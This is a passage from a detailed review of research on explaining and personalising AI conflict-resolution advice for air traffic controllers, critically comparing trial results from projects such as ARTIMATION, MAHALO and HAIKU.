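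The approach-withdrawal index gave no significant result in either paper. In the later analysis, it favoured the heat map (p = .070). In the 2024 analysis, it favoured the heat map among students and the storyboard among experts, although the experts rejected the storyboard in the debriefings. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index reflected the experts' immediate attraction to the storyboard, before they considered how it would work in practice. The experts' result may also be due to chance or a reaction to a novel picture.

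According to CORDIS, ARTIMATION also developed a system that can switch between levels of transparency based on the user's measured workload, stress and acceptance. If such a system had relied on the experts' approach-withdrawal readings, it might have shown them storyboards.

### The same questions, opposite answers

The two papers contradict each other on which display people wanted to use. Both merged the statements about future use and liking the interface into one score, which Cartocci and colleagues renamed "willingness to use". Hurter and colleagues reported in 2024 that this score was significantly higher with the black-box display (p = .033), but Cartocci and colleagues reported that it was significantly higher with the heat map (p = .048).

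The participants were the same people, since both papers describe 11 experts aged 34 to 51 and 10 students aged 20 to 26, with the same numbers of men and women, at the same school. The later paper leaves out the storyboard and describes two scenarios for each display, one of them for practice, while the earlier paper describes three. But both state that participants answered these questions after each display, and the later paper doesn't mention that its result reverses the earlier one.

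The final published version doesn't settle which display scored higher. Its tables show that the scores differed, but this kind of test gives the same result whichever display scored higher. The text and tables give no average score for either display, so only the paper's wording indicates the direction of the difference. According to the paper's interview summary, experts favoured the black-box display.

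Across the two statements combined, the nine experts' averages were 3.5 for the black-box display and 2.5 for the heat map, which makes the contradiction sharper. If those nine are among the 11 experts in the final sample, the other 12 participants would have had to score the heat map an average of 0.75 points higher than the black-box display for the two displays to have equal averages overall. Most of those 12 were students, so experts and students should then have reacted to the displays very differently, but Cartocci and colleagues found no significant difference of that kind (p = .427).

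The questionnaire result for the whole group therefore can't count as evidence for either display. The experts' preference is better supported, because they also stated it in the debriefings and both papers report it. In the accepted manuscript of the later paper, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) list three datasets in an online archive. If these include the questionnaire answers, anyone could recalculate the two averages. ARTIMATION (2022) placed the project's full validation report in the same archive, but readers have to request access.

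## Does it matter more that advice is explained or that it matches the controller's own?

ARTIMATION varied the display but not the advice. MAHALO varied both, so it could compare the effect of explaining an advisory with the effect of matching it to the controller.

Before the trials were complete, Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, gave each combination a nickname:

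| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Low conformance | Stupid AI: strange advice, reason unclear | Peculiar AI: strange advice, reason clear |
| High conformance | Confusing AI: right advice, reason unclear | Perfect AI: right advice, reason clear |

The project's original plan allowed for unfamiliar advice that improved on the controller's own solution, whereas in the table matching advice counts as right and unfamiliar advice as strange. In *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control*, Westin, Hilburn and colleagues (2020) wanted a system that could use the controller's known preference to explain why its advice differed and why it was better.

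Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, predicted that controllers would accept more advisories when these matched their own solutions, and also when the display showed more information. They expected controllers to trust optimised advice less than matching advice.

### How the researchers made the advice

In the first session, each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers used six scenarios six times each, rotating them as in MUFASA. In every scenario, two aircraft at the same level were heading for a closest point of approach (CPA) of zero. The researchers used the controllers' solutions to make the group and personal advice, but not the third kind, which they called optimal.

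The group advisories came from a convolutional neural network, a type often used to classify images. Its input was a picture of the solution space diagram. Nunes and colleagues chose the diagram because people can read it too, so the controller and the software would work from the same picture. They cropped it to the half ahead of the aircraft, rotated it so the current heading pointed up, and shrank it to 128 by 64 pixels.

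The network passes 2-by-2-pixel filters over the picture and records how well each patch matches each filter. One filter might respond to the edge of a shaded zone. The network then keeps only the strongest response in each block of four, which halves the picture's height and width. After three layers of filters, the last layers combine the remaining numbers into a probability for each possible answer.

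In the trials, the possible answers were 16 ranges of turn, eight to each side: 1 to 10 degrees, 11 to 15, and so on up to 45. If controllers had mostly turned 15 degrees right in similar pictures, the network should give the highest probability to 11 to 15 degrees right. In the earlier crossing example, a turn of 11 degrees gives a CPA of 5.4 miles and a turn of 15 degrees gives 7.4. Two solutions with the same label can therefore differ by 2 miles in CPA, and differences of that size turned out to matter to controllers.

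*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, is the main account of the trials. The group model for the Italian trial learned from 720 solutions. The group model for the Swedish trial learned from 1,296, including the 720 Italian ones, so more than half of the solutions behind the Swedish "group" advice came from Italy.

The team had meant to train a separate network for each controller as well. An earlier version, trained on twelve novices, had predicted each person's choices better than a model of the whole group did. But 36 solutions per controller were too few. Nunes and colleagues' method sets aside a fifth of the examples for checking, which would leave about 29 to train a network with 16 possible answers.

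Westin and colleagues instead looked for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions and built the personal advisories from them. They had only six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers varied the aircraft they moved, the direction of the turn or the separation they left. (Bonelli and colleagues' early summary describes the personal advisories as exact replays, as in MUFASA, but the final paper and CORDIS both describe them as constructed.) The trials therefore tested personal advice, but not advice from a network trained on one controller's solutions.

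The optimal advisories came from a geometric resolver called modified voltage potential, which treats aircraft like electric charges. The aircraft being steered is repelled by other aircraft and attracted to its destination. The resolver needs two main settings, the separation to aim for and how far ahead to look. A Q-learning program chose these settings to avoid losses of separation while keeping the aircraft close to its planned path, and the resolver used them to work out the turn.

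The programs for Italy and Sweden had different settings to choose from and gave very different advice for the same conflicts. In Italy, the optimal advisories appeared 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for CPAs of 6.6 and 7.7 miles, with turns of about 15 degrees. In Sweden, they appeared after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for CPAs of 10.7 and 10.5 miles.

In the crossing example, A would have to turn about 13 degrees for a CPA of 6.6 miles and about 22 degrees for 10.7, or more if it turned late. A program designed to keep aircraft near their planned path would normally select the smaller turn. "Optimal" here means only that the advice came from the optimiser, so a better solution may have existed.

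### Eighteen encounters with two conflicts

The same controllers returned six weeks later in Italy and four weeks later in Sweden. Of the 34 who took part, Westin and colleagues excluded two with faulty data and analysed 18 Italians and 14 Swedes. Other accounts from the project give 35 or 36 participants. The training data match the higher figure, with 1,296 solutions at 36 per person, so two controllers may have done only the first session. The Italians had 21 years of experience on average and the Swedes 16.5, far more than MUFASA's controllers.

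The researchers used three displays. The plainest showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added a text explanation that included the CPA the advisory aimed for. The 2020 plan was to explain why the software's solution was better than the controller's own, but neither the diagram nor the text does this.

Each controller worked through 18 runs, in which two conflicts each appeared once with every combination of advice and display. The aircraft's paths were at 68 degrees to each other in one conflict and 134 degrees in the other. The order of the runs varied between controllers to even out the effects of learning and boredom. Software handled routine work, such as handing aircraft over to the next sector and giving climb clearances, while the controller supervised.

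When an advisory appeared, the controller could accept it, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its level. Only Swedish controllers could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft. Italian controllers who would normally have done that could not, so it is hard to compare acceptance between the two countries.

The simulator then paused while the controller rated their agreement with the advice, its similarity to their own solution, and how well they understood it. They rated their workload at the end of the run. The other three measures were acceptance, response time and how far the controller changed the CPA. Bonelli and colleagues list trust as a topic in a questionnaire that controllers filled in afterwards, but it was not one of the seven measures.

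### Optimal advice won in Italy and lost in Sweden

These were the main differences between the three kinds of advice:

| | Italy, 68° | Italy, 134° | Sweden, 68° | Sweden, 134° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Optimal above personal and group | Depended on the display | Personal and optimal above group | Personal and group above optimal |
| Mostly accepted as given | Optimal | No significant difference | Personal | Personal and group |
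| Response time | No significant difference | No significant difference | Personal faster than group | No significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference | Lowest with personal, highest with optimal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Average change to the CPA | Optimal 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 | No significant difference | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimal 2.02 | Largest with optimal |

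The workload result is weak. Workload differed overall among the three kinds of advice (p = .044), but no pair differed significantly. Changes to the closest point of approach (CPA) in Sweden's 68-degree conflict also differed significantly overall but not between any pair.

The results for agreement are stronger but harder to reconcile. In Italy's 68-degree conflict, controllers agreed significantly more with the optimal advice than with the personal advice, which was based on their own solutions. In Sweden's 134-degree conflict, they preferred both the personal and the group advice to the optimal advice (p < .001 for each). According to CORDIS, conformance had an effect, but "not in a uniform direction".

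Westin and colleagues suggest that the reversals come from how they made the advisories. The personal ones were unstable because each was based on six solutions. The similarity ratings support this explanation. In the 68-degree conflict, the Italians rated the optimal advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was, and the difference was significant with the plainest display (p = .005). The personal advisories for that conflict had failed to capture what the controllers would do, so the result doesn't show that controllers prefer optimised advice to their own solutions.

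Wherever the kind of advice affected agreement overall, controllers gave higher agreement scores to the advice they considered more like their own. That fits the theory behind conformance. However, controllers gave both ratings during the same pause, and someone who likes an advisory may be more willing to agree that "the system solved the conflict the same way I would have".

The optimal advice in Sweden also aimed for a wider separation than most of the personal advice and arrived later, when some controllers may already have decided what to do. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, recommend giving advice before the controller has decided. The Swedish results can't show whether the controllers disliked the separation, the timing or both. For some controllers, two kinds of advice were nearly identical, which would have hidden any difference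 in how controllers responded to each.

### Explaining more did not raise agreement

The display had no significant main effect across the three kinds of advice. The trends Westin and colleagues did see went against their prediction, with acceptance and agreement sometimes highest on the plainest display.

One result did depend on the display. In Italy's 134-degree conflict, agreement with the group advice rose as the display revealed more, while agreement with the personal and optimal advice fell (p = .011 for the interaction). Agreement should have risen for all three if explanations simply made advice more convincing.

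Finding no main effect of the display does not rule one out. For acceptance, similarity and understanding, the test compared all nine combinations of advice and display at once, so it could not isolate the display's effect. Only the tests for agreement, workload, response time and changes to the CPA could do that. With 14 or 18 people, the tests could also have missed a modest effect.

The results also don't show whether controllers read the text. The researchers in Malmö recorded eye movements, according to MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed*, but Westin and colleagues' analysis doesn't use them. A controller who looked only at the heading line would have found all three displays much the same.

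*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* gives another reason why explanations might fail to raise acceptance. An explanation could show a controller that advice matching their own habits is inefficient, leading them to reject it. The survey presents this as a finding of MAHALO's 2020 paper, but that paper was published before the trials and described the project's plans. The drop in agreement with personal advice in Italy is consistent with the idea, but the trials did not compare how efficient the advisories were, so it remains a guess.

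### How much separation does the controller want?

Westin and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that the diagram and the text both made it easier to see the closest point of approach (CPA) that an advisory aimed for. A controller who prefers to leave 10 miles might not object to an advisory shown as a heading line, but would notice if text gave its target as 7.7 miles.

To examine this, they calculated the average separation each controller had left when solving conflicts by hand and compared it with the CPA of the optimal advisory. They then divided the controllers into two equal groups by how close their preferred separation was to the advice.

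In Italy's 134-degree conflict, with the fullest display, the closer group changed the advised CPA by a median of 0 miles and the farther group by 2.57 miles. The closer group also accepted more of the advice. In Sweden's 134-degree conflict, with the same display, the median changes were 1.05 miles for the closer group and 3.24 miles for the farther group, and the closer group agreed more with the advice.

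Both Swedish groups reduced the separation. A cut of 3.24 miles from the advised 10.5 leaves a little over 7, which is still well above the legal minimum and probably keeps the aircraft closer to its route. These controllers may have improved on the optimiser's advice by its own criterion of staying near the planned path.

As the display revealed more, the closer group's responses to the optimal advice generally stayed the same or became more favourable. The farther group's responses generally became less favourable, as these controllers made more changes to the advice and rated their agreement and understanding lower. Westin and colleagues treat this pattern as their most important result. It combines two claims: that controllers respond better to advice near their preferred separation, and that explanations strengthen this effect.

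The first claim holds up fairly well. With seven measures, three displays, two conflicts and two countries, there were 84 possible comparisons between the groups. If preferences made no difference, about four would be significant by chance. Westin and colleagues report eleven, ten of them in the expected direction. Because the same people gave several related ratings, these eleven results are weaker evidence than they would be from independent tests. A strict correction for 84 comparisons would leave at most one of them significant, the change to the CPA in Italy's 134-degree conflict. That is also the least surprising result, since people who prefer a different separation have more to change.

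There is less evidence for the second claim. Six of the eleven significant differences appeared with the fullest display, one with the diagram alone and four with the plain line. In one of those four, from Italy's 68-degree conflict, the farther group agreed with the advice more than the closer group did. If each addition to the display made preferences matter more, the diagram should have produced more differences than the plain line. Westin and colleagues tested each display separately and report no test of whether the gap between the groups grew from one display to the next. With seven or nine people in a group, chance can easily make a gap significant on one display and not on another.

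The groups were rather arbitrary. A controller whose preferred CPA was 2 miles from the advised one belonged to the "farther" group in Italy's 134-degree conflict, but to the "closer" group in the other three cases. The nearest members of the two groups differed by only a fraction of a mile. The split also ignored direction, so it put controllers who wanted more separation than advised together with those who wanted less.

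### Should an explanation make people accept more?

The MAHALO team first assumed that transparency would increase understanding, acceptance and agreement. After the trials, they questioned whether higher acceptance was the right goal. In their thought experiment, reported by CORDIS, faulty software gives poor advice and shows its reasoning. The controller should then agree with it less, so acceptance, like trust, should depend on how good the advice is.

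This argument is convincing and applies to other trials too. Even an exact acceptance rate from TAPAS could not have shown whether the table reassured controllers about good advisories or failed to warn them about poor ones.

Westin and colleagues argue that what counts as optimal depends partly on the controller's preferences, so aiming for higher acceptance of even an optimal algorithm would be misleading. They think an explanation should help the controller understand the advice and decide whether it suits the situation. By that standard, the display worked when a controller who wanted 10 miles saw an advisory for 7.7 and changed it.

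That may be true, but the controller had not caught a mistake. Every optimal advisory aimed for at least 6.6 miles of separation, well above the legal minimum of 5. Controllers can have good reasons to prefer different margins, since a wide one protects against wind and slow pilots while a narrow one saves distance, but the optimal advisories were reasonable either way. Helping someone notice that advice differs from their preference is easier than helping them notice that it is wrong, and Westin and colleagues describe no deliberately faulty advisories.

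The argument also makes the explanations very hard to criticise, because a rise in acceptance can be taken to show that the explanation convinced people, and a fall that it helped them reject unsuitable advice. Researchers would need an independent measure of the advice's quality to tell whether a fall was desirable. They could get one by mixing faulty advisories with good ones and checking whether a richer display reduced acceptance of only the faulty ones.

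### From the results to the guidelines

Cocchioni and colleagues drew twenty guidelines from the project, several of which follow from the results. For example, they warn that more transparency can reduce acceptance, and they consider the target separation a suitable setting to personalise. They also suggest that machine-learned optimisation suits planning better than conflict resolution, where controllers need software that behaves predictably.

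Some of the other guidelines go beyond the evidence. Cocchioni and colleagues find the greatest benefit in personalised advice with low transparency, the combination labelled "confusing" in the table. They conclude that transparency "is not required" as long as the system does the right thing. But a controller needs some way to know when it does, and resemblance to their own solution isn't enough. Personalised advice also didn't always do well with the plainest display. The Italians had found the optimal advice more like their own with that display.

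According to another guideline, advice modelled on the group adds no benefit for acceptance or agreement. In Sweden's 134-degree conflict, however, controllers agreed with the group advice significantly more than with the optimal advice. Cocchioni and colleagues' revised guidelines, based on both MAHALO and ARTIMATION, omit this one and soften the conclusion about transparency, which is now "not necessarily required".

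The recommendation to let controllers adjust or reject advisories depends less on which kind of advice is best. Controllers appreciated being able to nudge an advisory or, in Sweden, reject it and use the other aircraft instead. Cocchioni and colleagues think this freedom is worth a slight loss of performance when a controller changes an optimal solution into a worse one. They argue that controllers who are responsible for safety should also have the authority to decide.

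### The case for and against personal advice

Controllers can find optimised advice unacceptable for reasons unrelated to their individual habits. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes how optimisers often produce routes that satisfy every mathematical constraint but look "erratic or robotic" to controllers. Such routes can also be hard to put into standard radio phrases. Controllers expect tidy headings and familiar traffic flows, which are difficult to write into a cost function. A model trained on controllers' solutions can learn these conventions without anyone having to define them. Controllers share many of them, so this is as much an argument for imitating controllers in general as for imitating each one.

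The personalisation survey describes a study by Guleria and colleagues that looked for a middle way. Their software generated several advisories between the one closest to the controller's usual behaviour and the one with the shortest travel time. It gave each a score for conformance and a score for efficiency, and chose the highest weighted sum:

Total = w × conformance + (1 − w) × efficiency

Suppose a controller would normally turn aircraft A in the crossing example by 20 degrees, leaving 9.8 miles, while the most efficient option the software considers is 12 degrees, leaving 5.9. A turn of 16 degrees leaves 7.9 miles. With invented scores and w set to 0.5, the choice would look like this:

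| Turn | Conformance | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 degrees | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 16 degrees | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 20 degrees | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The controllers in the study liked the fully matching advisory best, with the balanced one close behind and the most efficient one last. They may therefore accept a small loss of conformance, and the software can look for solutions that gain a lot of efficiency in return.

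The main practical objection to personal models is that they need a lot of data. Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts to model two controllers, about eight times as many per person as MAHALO had, and their models predicted only heading changes. Predicting changes of level or speed as well would take more data. The models would also be harder to certify, because the software would behave differently for each user. If it kept learning, somebody would have to keep checking that it had not learned anything undesirable. Westin worries that such software could lead controllers to accept bad advice, and the survey raises the same concern.

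Personalized advice can even push controllers away from their own style. CORDIS points out that MAHALO's advisories always moved one aircraft, but some controllers solved conflicts by turning both slightly. The software could not offer these controllers their own solution, and its advisory became the starting point for their decision. Controllers also have the extra task of reading each advisory and comparing it with their own plan.

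### An adjustable margin

Westin and colleagues propose a compromise in which the software looks for the best solution but lets the controller adjust certain settings. They think the separation margin is the most promising of these. In the crossing example, setting it to 6 miles would produce a turn of about 12 degrees, and setting it to 10 miles would produce one of about 20. The software would still choose which aircraft to turn, in which direction and when.

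This would avoid much of the data problem, since the controller would supply a number that the software would otherwise need hundreds of recorded conflicts to infer. The controller would also know what the number meant. But the margin may not be the most important preference. Westin and colleagues grouped the controllers by separation and report no similar analysis for timing, direction or choice of aircraft. Cocchioni and colleagues note that the choice of aircraft seems important to some controllers but not to others. The richer displays also drew attention to separation, which could have made controllers care about it more than usual.

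Newer software could, in principle, let a controller change the margin and see the new route at once. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) extends the idea behind the solution space diagram to routes with several turns. The faster version of the planner takes an average of 3.2 milliseconds to find a route through a Dutch sector, and an extension lets it trade delay against separation. Zou and colleagues have not tested the planner with controllers, although the Maastricht control centre has used a display based on the diagram's principle since 2024.

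Nunes and colleagues recognised before the trials that imitating the controller gives up the benefit of better solutions. MAHALO's guidelines therefore recommend that software optimise its solutions and adapt them to the individual where feasible, and explain them when they go against the controller's preference.

An adjustable margin still gives up some efficiency. Suppose A turns right to pass behind B, turns back when it is level with the crossing point, and rejoins its route 40 miles further on. A margin of 6 miles adds about 1.8 miles to the flight, and a margin of 10 adds about 5.3. If the controller prefers the wider margin, A flies an extra 3.5 miles, or 26 seconds, each time. MAHALO's seven measures didn't include distance or delay, so the trials can't show how much efficiency was lost by personalizing the advice. The loss would probably be greatest in conflicts with several aircraft,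 where good solutions are harder to find by habit, but both of MAHALO's conflicts involved only two.

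## When does a controller want an explanation?

ARTIMATION and MAHALO tested explanations that researchers had already designed. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked controllers whether they need explanations at all.

Eight licensed controllers from four countries took part by video call, for two to three and a half hours each. They had 7.8 years of experience on average, and three were instructors. Only three had a licence for area control, which includes en-route work. The others handled traffic near airports.

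The researchers asked each controller to imagine a busy sector in which software had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the level of another. They then went through eleven goals a controller might have in that situation, adapted from a framework for other uses of AI, such as predicting diabetes risk. For each goal, the controllers said whether they would accept the software's help, whether they would need an explanation, and what the explanation should contain.

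| The controller's goal | Need for an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report afterwards | All eight |
| Justify the action to a supervisor | Seven |
| Find out why two similar conflicts got different advice | Six |
| Learn new solutions from the software | Six |
| Check that the advisory is safe | Strong |
| Check whether the software unfairly favours some aircraft | Strong |
| Settle a disagreement with the software | Half |
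| Improve the advisory slightly | Half |
| Weigh the effect on another sector | Half |
| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | One, and two more on request |
| Confirm advice that matches their own plan | None, but one on request |

The clearest need had little to do with controlling traffic. When the controllers ranked the goals by importance, reports and supervisors came last, with median ranks of 9.25 and 9.5 out of 11, while safety came first with 1.5. (With only eight people, the differences in rank were not statistically significant overall, p = .098.)

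For their reports, the controllers also hoped the software would replay the traffic, transcribe what people had said, cite the regulations and help them put their own reasons into words. None of this explains the advisory. Two thought it could write the report "in a way that protects me". Such a report would help the controller but may not record why they acted. The unanimous result therefore overstates how much controllers want to know about a resolver's reasoning.

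More surprisingly, five of the eight participants saw no need for an explanation when they doubted an unfamiliar system. One pointed out that a person who distrusts the software will distrust its explanations too. Fennedy and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations help to build trust, especially early on. Their participants' answers fit better with the TAPAS team's conclusion that trust comes from seeing the software produce good solutions.

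Controllers also differed on whether they would want an explanation when they disagreed with an advisory. One said they would have no use for the reasons after rejecting it, while another said an explanation could completely change their decision. The controllers were all predicting what they would want in an imaginary conflict, and they might want something different when given real advice.

### One conflict at three moments

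The crossing example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose aircraft A and B are both 30 miles from the crossing when the resolver proposes turning A 20 degrees right, behind B, but the controller had planned to turn B left, behind A.

If A makes the advised 20-degree turn at once, the closest point of approach (CPA) will be 7.4 miles. If A waits one minute, the same turn gives a CPA of 5.4 miles, and after about 72 seconds it gives the legal minimum of 5. A sharper turn of 30 degrees would still leave 5 miles if A made it 13.7 miles from the crossing, so the controller has about two minutes to act.

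In that time, the controller mainly needs to know what is wrong with turning B. If a left turn would take B within 3 miles of a third aircraft, C, the display could show "A right 20: 7.4 miles. B left: conflict with C" and highlight C on the radar screen. The controller could read this in a few seconds and check it against the traffic. Participants in the study by Fennedy and colleagues suggested something very similar, a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant aircraft or brings up a short text in keywords instead of full sentences. An explanation of why the software chose one option over another is called contrastive, and the researchers recommend that it cover the option the controller had in mind.

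Before a shift, the controller has time to study how the resolver behaves in general. Suppose the resolver advised turning aircraft A rather than B, and its message gave aircraft C as the reason. An instructor could load that conflict into a simulator, remove C and run the resolver again. If it now advises turning B, C was probably the reason for the original advice. If it still advises turning A, the message about C was true of the traffic but did not explain the resolver's choice. The instructor could then change A's speed in small steps to find where the advice switches. A controller who has done this for a few dozen conflicts should be better at predicting the resolver's advice and noticing when it is odd.

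The controllers said that in their own training, instructors pause the simulator, point at the screen and talk, and trainees can stop the exercise to ask a question. Fennedy and colleagues therefore suggest that software should give explanations through a dialogue that allows follow-up questions. This would suit training better than a conflict with 72 seconds left to act.

Suppose the controller accepted the advisory but A did not start its turn until 85 seconds after the advisory appeared. The aircraft would then pass 4.6 miles apart, a loss of separation. An investigator would later want to know when the advisory appeared, what the display showed, when the controller accepted the advisory, and which alternatives the resolver had rejected. The controllers wanted explanations to appear in radar playbacks, with a picture of the traffic at the chosen moment. This requires the software to store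 each explanation when it issues the advisory, because the resolver might give a different one after retraining.

### What people want to see when they supervise drones

Controllers may need different information when software acts without waiting for their approval. To study this, Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, gave a questionnaire to 12 licensed controllers and 12 drone engineers and pilots from Europe and China. Participants imagined supervising software that routes drones around Rotterdam The Hague Airport and keeps them away from crewed aircraft.

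They rated the usefulness of 20 pieces of information on a five-point scale. Information about the proposed route and its results, such as the predicted minimum separation, provided what Zou and Borst call operational transparency. Information about how the route planner had searched, such as the routes it had explored and their costs, provided what they call engineering transparency. Limits on the flight, such as battery range and wind, counted towards both.

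Both groups found the operational information significantly more useful (p < .01). The effect sizes were .90 for controllers and .91 for drone experts, on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone with a preference preferred the operational information. More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see the planner's inner workings. Participants did not agree on what should make each item appear, though controllers generally preferred to click on an aircraft or point at it.

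Participants rated the information for three situations: one drone with a new route, one drone for which the planner could find no route, and several drones at once. Zou and Borst conclude that people want more engineering information when automation fails. Many participants said this in their comments, but the ratings support it less strongly. Zou and Borst's earlier paper, *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems*, gives the statistics for the first part of the survey, which described the information only in words. Controllers rated engineering information significantly higher when the planner found no route than when there were several drones (p = .009). They may have done so because the planner had failed, or because they had only one drone to think about. Comparing the two situations with one drone is fairer, and the paper reports no significant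 difference between them. The drone experts' ratings did not differ significantly between any of the situations.

In the second part, participants saw pictures of how the information might look. Controllers then found it less useful than they had expected when there was one drone, and more useful when there were several. The researchers left the failure out of this part to keep the questionnaire short.

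The preference for results over inner workings probably applies to airliners too, since half of the participants were controllers, and the controllers who tried TAPAS kept much the same facts on their screens. The wish for engineering detail after a failure applies less well. The drone supervisor has to find out why the planner is stuck, perhaps because the battery is too low or the planner's grid is too coarse to find a gap, but a controller whose resolver proposes nothing can solve the conflict by hand and leave the cause to the engineers. A display can also draw the drone planner's step-by-step search through possible routes, whereas a learned resolver like TAPAS's has no such search to show.

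Participants handled no traffic during the survey. Over half thought the extra information would not add much to their workload, but Zou and Borst warn that only a live simulation could test this.

### Explanations in layers

A tool can serve both hurried and idle controllers by showing very little of an explanation at first and letting them open the rest. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan et al., 2025) describes such a tool for tower controllers at Alicante airport in Spain. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) proposes the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use the single runway. A learned model predicts when each arrival will land, and an optimiser looks for the order that gets the last aircraft on or off the runway soonest. Hand-written rules turn the result into text.

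Construal level theory comes from psychology. It holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. Other researchers had used it to organise information for military commanders in six layers, from a ten-second summary to a full record that takes over an hour to absorb. ISA has four:

| Layer | Content | When | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
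| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before or during work | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | An aircraft's place in the sequence and the main reason for a change | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | During work | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of every change in the session | Afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

The controller opens layer 2 by pointing at an aircraft and layer 3 by clicking on its number in the sequence. The theory fits this design rather awkwardly, since it associates near events with detail, while ISA gives the least detail when the aircraft are closest. The layers make more sense as a way to fit the explanation to the time available for reading it. In the crossing conflict, the aircraft would lose about a third of a mile of separation while the controller read a ten-second explanation, and 2 miles during a one-minute explanation.

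Short explanations can also omit the reason for an advisory. In the examples that Venditti and colleagues give, the layer 2 text contains only the optimiser's answer: when an aircraft should use the runway and, if two aircraft have swapped places, which one now goes first. If the swap happened because an arrival slowed down unexpectedly, the controller would have to open layer 3 or work that out from the radar.

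The reading times are design targets, and the paper gives no measurements of understanding, workload or speed. Controllers had tried only simple early prototypes, and their comments led the team to remove unnecessary layers. The team planned to test a realistic version at the end of 2025. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists a second validation report covering all prototypes from HAIKU, the project behind ISA.

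*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which en-route controllers asked for a similar arrangement. Eight experienced instructors helped to design CODA, an assistant that takes over routine tasks and leaves conflicts to the controller. They wanted a brief cue when the assistant proposed or took over a task, with details available on request outside the main display, rather than richer or more frequent explanations. The resulting cues cover what changed, which flight it affects, why it is happening now, what will happen next and what the controller can do about it.

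An explanation is of little use to a controller who no longer has time to act on it. In one mode, CODA started a task by itself unless the controller cancelled it within five seconds. The instructors found five seconds much too short and asked for 10 or 15. The workshops produced requirements for the design, but the paper does not measure whether the cues helped anyone.

### What MAHALO and ARTIMATION recommend together

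In the joint guidelines from MAHALO and ARTIMATION, Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend transparency for tasks without time pressure, such as planning. They recommend more of it when the software's approach differs from the controller's, or when the controller doesn't understand the software well. They also say controllers should be able to decide what they see and when.

These recommendations conflict when a controller disagrees with an urgent advisory, because the disagreement is a reason to show an explanation but the lack of time is a reason to leave it out. In the crossing example, the controller wants to turn B, the resolver proposes turning A, and the advice will be out of date in just over a minute.

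Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that in urgent situations an advisory's target separation would be enough explanation, but here the controller also needs to know about the conflict with C. Turning B 20 degrees left also gives a CPA of 7.4 miles from A, so the target separation alone doesn't explain why the resolver preferred to turn A. The guidelines allow for this in principle, since they propose that either side could start a dialogue, with the controller asking for a reason or the software offering one when it detects disagreement. For instance, the software might offer a reason when the controller selects B while an advisory for A is open.

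The trials don't support one of the guidelines, which states that more transparency improves understanding of the system, its output and the situation. Participants in neither project reported significantly better understanding overall with the richer displays.

### Reasons at the time or reasons later?

There is a good case for limiting explanations to training and review. The TAPAS and ARTIMATION trials showed that controllers have little time to study them during a conflict. Zou and Borst also expect people to need less information as they become familiar with a system. One controller told Fennedy et al. that live traffic leaves no room for creative solutions, because they make a controller unpredictable to colleagues. The controller preferred solutions that others would accept without an explanation, which suggests that a resolver could reduce the need for explanations by giving unsurprising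 advice.

But training can only prepare controllers for how a resolver usually behaves. They most need a reason when an advisory departs from that pattern, and instructors can't rehearse that particular case with them. Explanations also matter for responsibility. A controller who turns A without knowing about C can read the log an hour later and correctly tell a supervisor that B had no room to turn, but the controller's only reason at the time was that the software had proposed it.

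The argument for giving reasons at the time is therefore stronger, but it applies only to reasons about the traffic. To take responsibility for the clearance, the controller has to know that it keeps A clear of all other aircraft and why the obvious alternative is worse. An explanation of how the network weighed its inputs can wait for training or an investigation.

Leaving all the reasons behind a "Why?" button would be risky, however, because people press it when something surprises them. Seven of the eight controllers saw no need for an explanation when the advice matched their own plan. Suppose the controller plans to turn A right and the resolver advises the same, both on the assumption that another aircraft to the south will stay level, when it is in fact about to climb into A's path. Because the advice matches the plan, the controller has no reason to press the button, and a predicted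 separation like the one in TAPAS's table would rest on the same assumption. The display would have to show the assumption automatically, in a few words such as "assumes traffic to the south stays level", so that a controller who knows about the climb can spot the mistake.

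## Do controllers judge the explanation or the quality of the control?

Most of the trials described so far showed controllers one advisory at a time. Controllers who watch software run a whole sector can also see whether it plans ahead, finishes what it starts and repeats its mistakes. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air navigation provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, builds programs that control simulated traffic and aims to have them propose clearances to controllers. In one of its studies, controllers commented on displays that explained what the programs were doing. In another, instructors marked the programs much as they would a trainee.

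### How Hawk and Falcon choose, and what the screen shows

Both studies used the same two programs, or agents. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Hawk, as a decision tree that engineers built from interviews with experts, instructors' feedback and training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising level sooner. Hawk chooses only the next clearance.

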